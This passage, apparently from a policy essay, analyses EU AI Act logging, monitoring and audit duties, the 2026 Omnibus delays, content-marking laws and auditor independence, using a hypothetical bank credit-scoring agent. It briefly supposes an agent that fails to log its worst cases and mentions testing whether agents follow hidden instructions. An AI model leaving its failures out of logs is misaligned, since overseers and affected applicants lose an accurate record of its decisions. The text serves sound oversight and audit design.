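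Suppliers now have more to lose by refusing to cooperate. In April 2026, MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported a provisional deal to extend cooperation duties to providers of general-purpose models and to make breaches punishable. The final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which lawyers call the Digital Omnibus on AI, made breaches of Article 25(4) punishable by fines.

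The bank could unintentionally become a provider. The European Commission's *Article 25* explains that a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. For example, the bank might buy a general office agent and instruct it to score loans. The bank would then have to build the log and monitor the system over its lifetime, although the original vendor would still have to cooperate.

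### What the texts leave open

Article 12 prescribes no log format. It lists specific fields, such as the start and end time of each use and the people who verified the result, only for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric traits such as faces. For credit scoring, the integrator has to decide which events serve the three purposes. Two integrators could therefore both claim to comply while producing logs that the same monitoring tool can't read.

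The Act also does not explicitly require logs to resist tampering. Help Net Security suggests that signed, linked receipts would satisfy the intent of Article 12, but that is one tool builder's interpretation. A regulator might accept ordinary access controls or ask for more after discovering an altered log.

Technical standards were supposed to settle such questions. In April 2026, Help Net Security reported that two relevant drafts were still incomplete. One, a European draft numbered prEN 18229-1, deals with human oversight as well as logging, while the other, the international draft ISO/IEC DIS 24970, deals only with logging. Once the EU recognises a European standard, a firm that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. Until then, each integrator has to make its own case that its log is adequate.

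A standard could still require logs of the wrong things. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors isn't enough for work that people and AI systems share, because many serious failures come from confusion about who was responsible or from oversight that was only nominal. If a loan officer approves the agent's rejection of the baker's loan application, an ordinary log would show that she clicked "approve", but not that she spent four seconds on the case and never opened the credit file.

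The paper is right that such details matter for oversight, but it also concludes that system-event logs alone don't satisfy Article 12. Article 12's wording allows that reading but doesn't clearly require it. Recording how long staff spend on each case would also increase surveillance of employees.

Many firms may struggle even with the basic duty. According to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that those policies cover their AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. The bank could test this with little effort by asking an employee to retrieve the complete trace of one application from five months ago.

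### The delay to December 2027

The Omnibus became law on 8 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July. It postponed some duties but not others:

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content from new systems |
| 2 December 2026 | The same marks for systems that were on the market before August; a ban on certain systems that produce sexual imagery |
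| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, including credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities |

The official reason for the delay was that standards, guidance and national authorities weren't ready. The European Union argued in the regulation's preamble that keeping the original date would have increased costs too much to be justified. This is plausible, because an integrator that spends €60,000 on a logging system and then has to replace it when the standard arrives pays twice to meet the same requirement.

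The argument against the delay is that most of what Article 12 requires doesn't depend on a standard. An integrator can record times, model versions and tool calls now and convert the format later, which usually costs much less than rebuilding the system. At 5,000 applications a day, the bank will process about 2.4 million in the 16 months between the old date and the new one. If it deletes the traces, nobody will be able to reconstruct how its agent treated those applicants.

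The delay also increases the number of systems that escape the duties. The Act exempts most high-risk systems that reach the market before the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. The Omnibus confirms that after one lawful sale, later copies of the same model are also exempt. An integrator that sells its first scoring agent in November 2027 could keep selling an identical agent in 2028 without adding a log. The rule discourages the integrator from improving an old design, though agents change so often that many exemptions may not last long. How long they last will depend largely on whether regulators treat a new underlying model as a significant change.

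Even with the extra time, guidance may come late, because the Omnibus gives the European Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for monitoring plans, three months before the duties begin. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to make the template binding, so that firms could tailor their monitoring. This flexibility suits a bank with established procedures, but it makes plans from different integrators harder to compare.

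A better compromise would probably have kept the original date for basic logging and six-month retention, but postponed the more complicated assessments. Firms would have started collecting evidence, and regulators could have been lenient about the format until the standards were ready.

### Marks and guardrails that are already compulsory

The Omnibus left the EU's rules on AI-generated content largely unchanged. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* explains that providers must mark generated content in a machine-readable form that is effective, reliable, robust and interoperable. The Commission has also published *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* to help companies and authorities apply the rule consistently. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, older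 systems got four extra months to comply, but only with the marking requirement. Duties such as disclosing deepfakes started in August for everyone.

The word "interoperable" seems relevant to the failures in Indicator's March 2026 audit, in which LinkedIn recognised marks from Google and OpenAI but none from Meta. However, these duties apply to companies that provide or use AI systems, not to a social network that only distributes someone else's picture. The network can therefore remove the mark even if the generator's developer complies fully.

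From 1 January 2027, California's AB 853, a 2025 amendment to the state's AI Transparency Act, requires online platforms with more than two million monthly users to check files for provenance data in widely adopted formats and let users inspect it. The platforms must also not knowingly strip this data where keeping it is technically feasible. Sites that host AI models for download must not knowingly offer image generators that lack the required marks, and makers of cameras and phones must offer provenance data from 2028. Each violation carries a civil penalty of $5,000, and each day counts as a separate violation.

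The two laws should work better together than either would alone. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that generators mark 60% of AI pictures and platforms label half of the marked ones, so users see a label on 30%. Raising only the marking rate to 95% would increase this to about 48%, while raising only the labeling rate to 95% would increase it to 57%. Raising both would increase it to about 90%. The example leaves out people who deliberately choose a generator that adds no marks.

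The EU's new ban on some sexual imagery goes further because it in effect requires guardrails. Since 2 December 2026, a company may not sell a system that foreseeably and repeatedly produces realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless reasonable safeguards prevent it. The preamble's examples include filters on prompts and outputs, limits on use, and software that detects abuse. The safeguards must reflect current best practice and be shown to work, so a company also needs test results.

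The ban avoids some of the usual problems with prescribing technology because it prohibits a harm and lets the company choose its guardrails, including better filters as they appear. It also takes account of how a company released its system, since a developer can correct misuse on its own website more easily than in a model that people have already downloaded. But "reasonable" and "adequate" will remain vague until regulators or courts decide some cases.

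### Outside audits and what auditors need

The AI Act doesn't require an outside audit before a bank uses a credit-scoring agent. The integrator assesses its own system, and the authorities can investigate later. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems may need an outside body's approval. The EU's conformity mark on a scoring agent therefore doesn't mean that an independent expert has tested the log.

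American states have concentrated on the companies that develop the most capable models. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Her office said at the signing that the act would require large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An auditor can check whether a developer keeps the specific promises in its published protocol, but the act does not regulate how the bank uses its agent.

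The White House accord of September 2026 includes internal controls, a board committee and outside auditors. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so its effect will depend on how much access the companies choose to give.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for how much an audit proves. At the lowest, which they consider the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly examine a particular system. At the second, auditors see more confidential information and assess the whole company. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Neither of the top two levels is feasible yet, which fits Ansari's finding that none of his twenty mechanisms was adequate against a highly capable, dishonest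 deployer.

Higher levels require access to confidential material, such as model internals, governance records and interviews with staff. The proposal also covers AI systems that a developer uses only internally, so auditors might need transcripts from the developer's coding agents. To protect secrets, a few auditors could read sensitive material on the company's premises under a confidentiality agreement, or an AI system could summarise material too sensitive to share.

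The deployment stack has to support this kind of access. For the bank's credit-scoring agent, an auditor's questions would translate into features like these:

| What the auditor wants to know | What the software has to provide |
|---|---|
| Did the guardrail run all year? | A dated record of every change to its settings |
| Has anyone altered the log? | Hashes of the records, saved outside the bank's control |
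| Do staff act on alerts? | The times when each alert arrived and closed, and the results of planted cases |
| Do last month's findings still hold? | An automatic notice when the model, tools or settings change |
| Can an outsider read traces safely? | Read-only search that records what the auditor opened |

With good traces, an audit can take fairly little work. If an auditor reads 300 randomly chosen traces and finds no serious errors, the auditor can be fairly confident that the true error rate is below 1%, because at a rate of 1% the chance of that result would be about 5% (0.99^300). This works only if the auditor draws the sample from all applications. If the bank chooses the traces, or if the agent fails to log its worst cases, finding no errors in 300 traces is very weak evidence that the error rate is low.

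Retention periods also limit what an auditor can see. A firm that keeps logs for only six months and has one audit each December will have deleted everything from before June. The auditor could instead take a random sample of the logs every month, which would also make it harder for the firm to tidy up its records before an audit. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend combining periodic reviews, extra reviews after major changes, and continuous automated checks on things that change quickly.

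To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues propose mandatory disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditor and developer, and standard contract terms that stop companies from seeking out a lenient auditor. They also want a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that inspects the auditors of public companies in the United States. In 2025, California legislators considered a more limited step, AB 1405, a bill under which AI auditors would enrol with a state agency.

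Auditors may need legal protection too. Someone who tests whether an agent will follow hidden instructions can easily break the vendor's terms of use and lose access or face a lawsuit. Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours, rules that protect auditors and researchers who act in good faith and follow established practices.

An early version of another California bill, SB 813, would have created a safe harbour for audited companies, giving developers some protection in injury lawsuits if an approved private body had certified their AI. This would give developers a strong reason to seek audits, but it would also reward them for finding the most lenient certifier, and it could leave an injured person without compensation because an auditor missed a fault.

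### Objections to legal mandates

Critics often complain that mandates turn safety into paperwork. IAPP describes teams that point to an organisational chart as proof of human oversight, when the useful evidence would be a named reviewer, the events that require that person to step in, and a record of what happened when the AI system behaved abnormally. Brundage and colleagues fear that audits could become "a checkbox exercise". Regulators can reduce this risk by testing the mechanism itself. For example, an inspector will learn more by asking the bank to produce the baker's trace within an hour than by reading its retention policy.

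Small integrators have a stronger complaint, because a compliant log takes as much work to design however little they sell. The Omnibus makes some concessions, such as extending to all small and medium-sized firms a simplified quality-management procedure that was previously limited to the very smallest. Ansari cites a proposal by Williams and co-authors to go further and try voluntary guidance, along with duties on model developers, before directly regulating the firms that build on their models. But integrators choose the tools and the hooks, so a law that left integrators out would miss some of the best places to control an agent. Requiring agent platforms to include a standard log would spread the cost of designing it over many more customers.

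Detailed rules can also become outdated. The AI Act mostly avoids this by stating the purpose of logs instead of listing the fields they must contain, but this leaves firms less certain about what to record. Detailed technical standards could reduce that uncertainty, provided that regulators can revise them without a new law.

Weak enforcement is probably the biggest concern. Most breaches of the logging duties can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The Act applies the lower of these limits to small and medium-sized firms, although Help Net Security states that the higher one applies to every company. An integrator with a turnover of €20 million could therefore be fined at most €600,000. If compliance costs €60,000 a year, the threat of the maximum fine justifies the expense only if the integrator expects at least a 10% chance of receiving it each year.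 With a more typical fine of, say, €150,000, the chance would have to be at least 40%. The risk of losing customers who refuse to buy non-compliant products could easily be a stronger reason to comply than the risk of a fine.

Logs may also be deleted before investigators ask for them. The EU's AI Office supervises many systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and it has five years from an infringement to impose a fine. If a model developer sold its own agent for screening job applicants, it could lawfully delete the logs after six months unless another law required it to keep them longer. For the remaining four and a half years, the Office could still fine the developer for an infringement but might lack the evidence to prove it.

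Public bodies that protect fundamental rights face the same difficulty. The Omnibus lets them obtain, through the supervising authority, machine-readable records that firms keep under the AI Act. An equality body could use these records to check whether the bank's agent had turned down qualified applicants from one district. It would need traces from many applicants, since one rejection rarely reveals a pattern, and firms may have deleted some of those traces before anyone complains.
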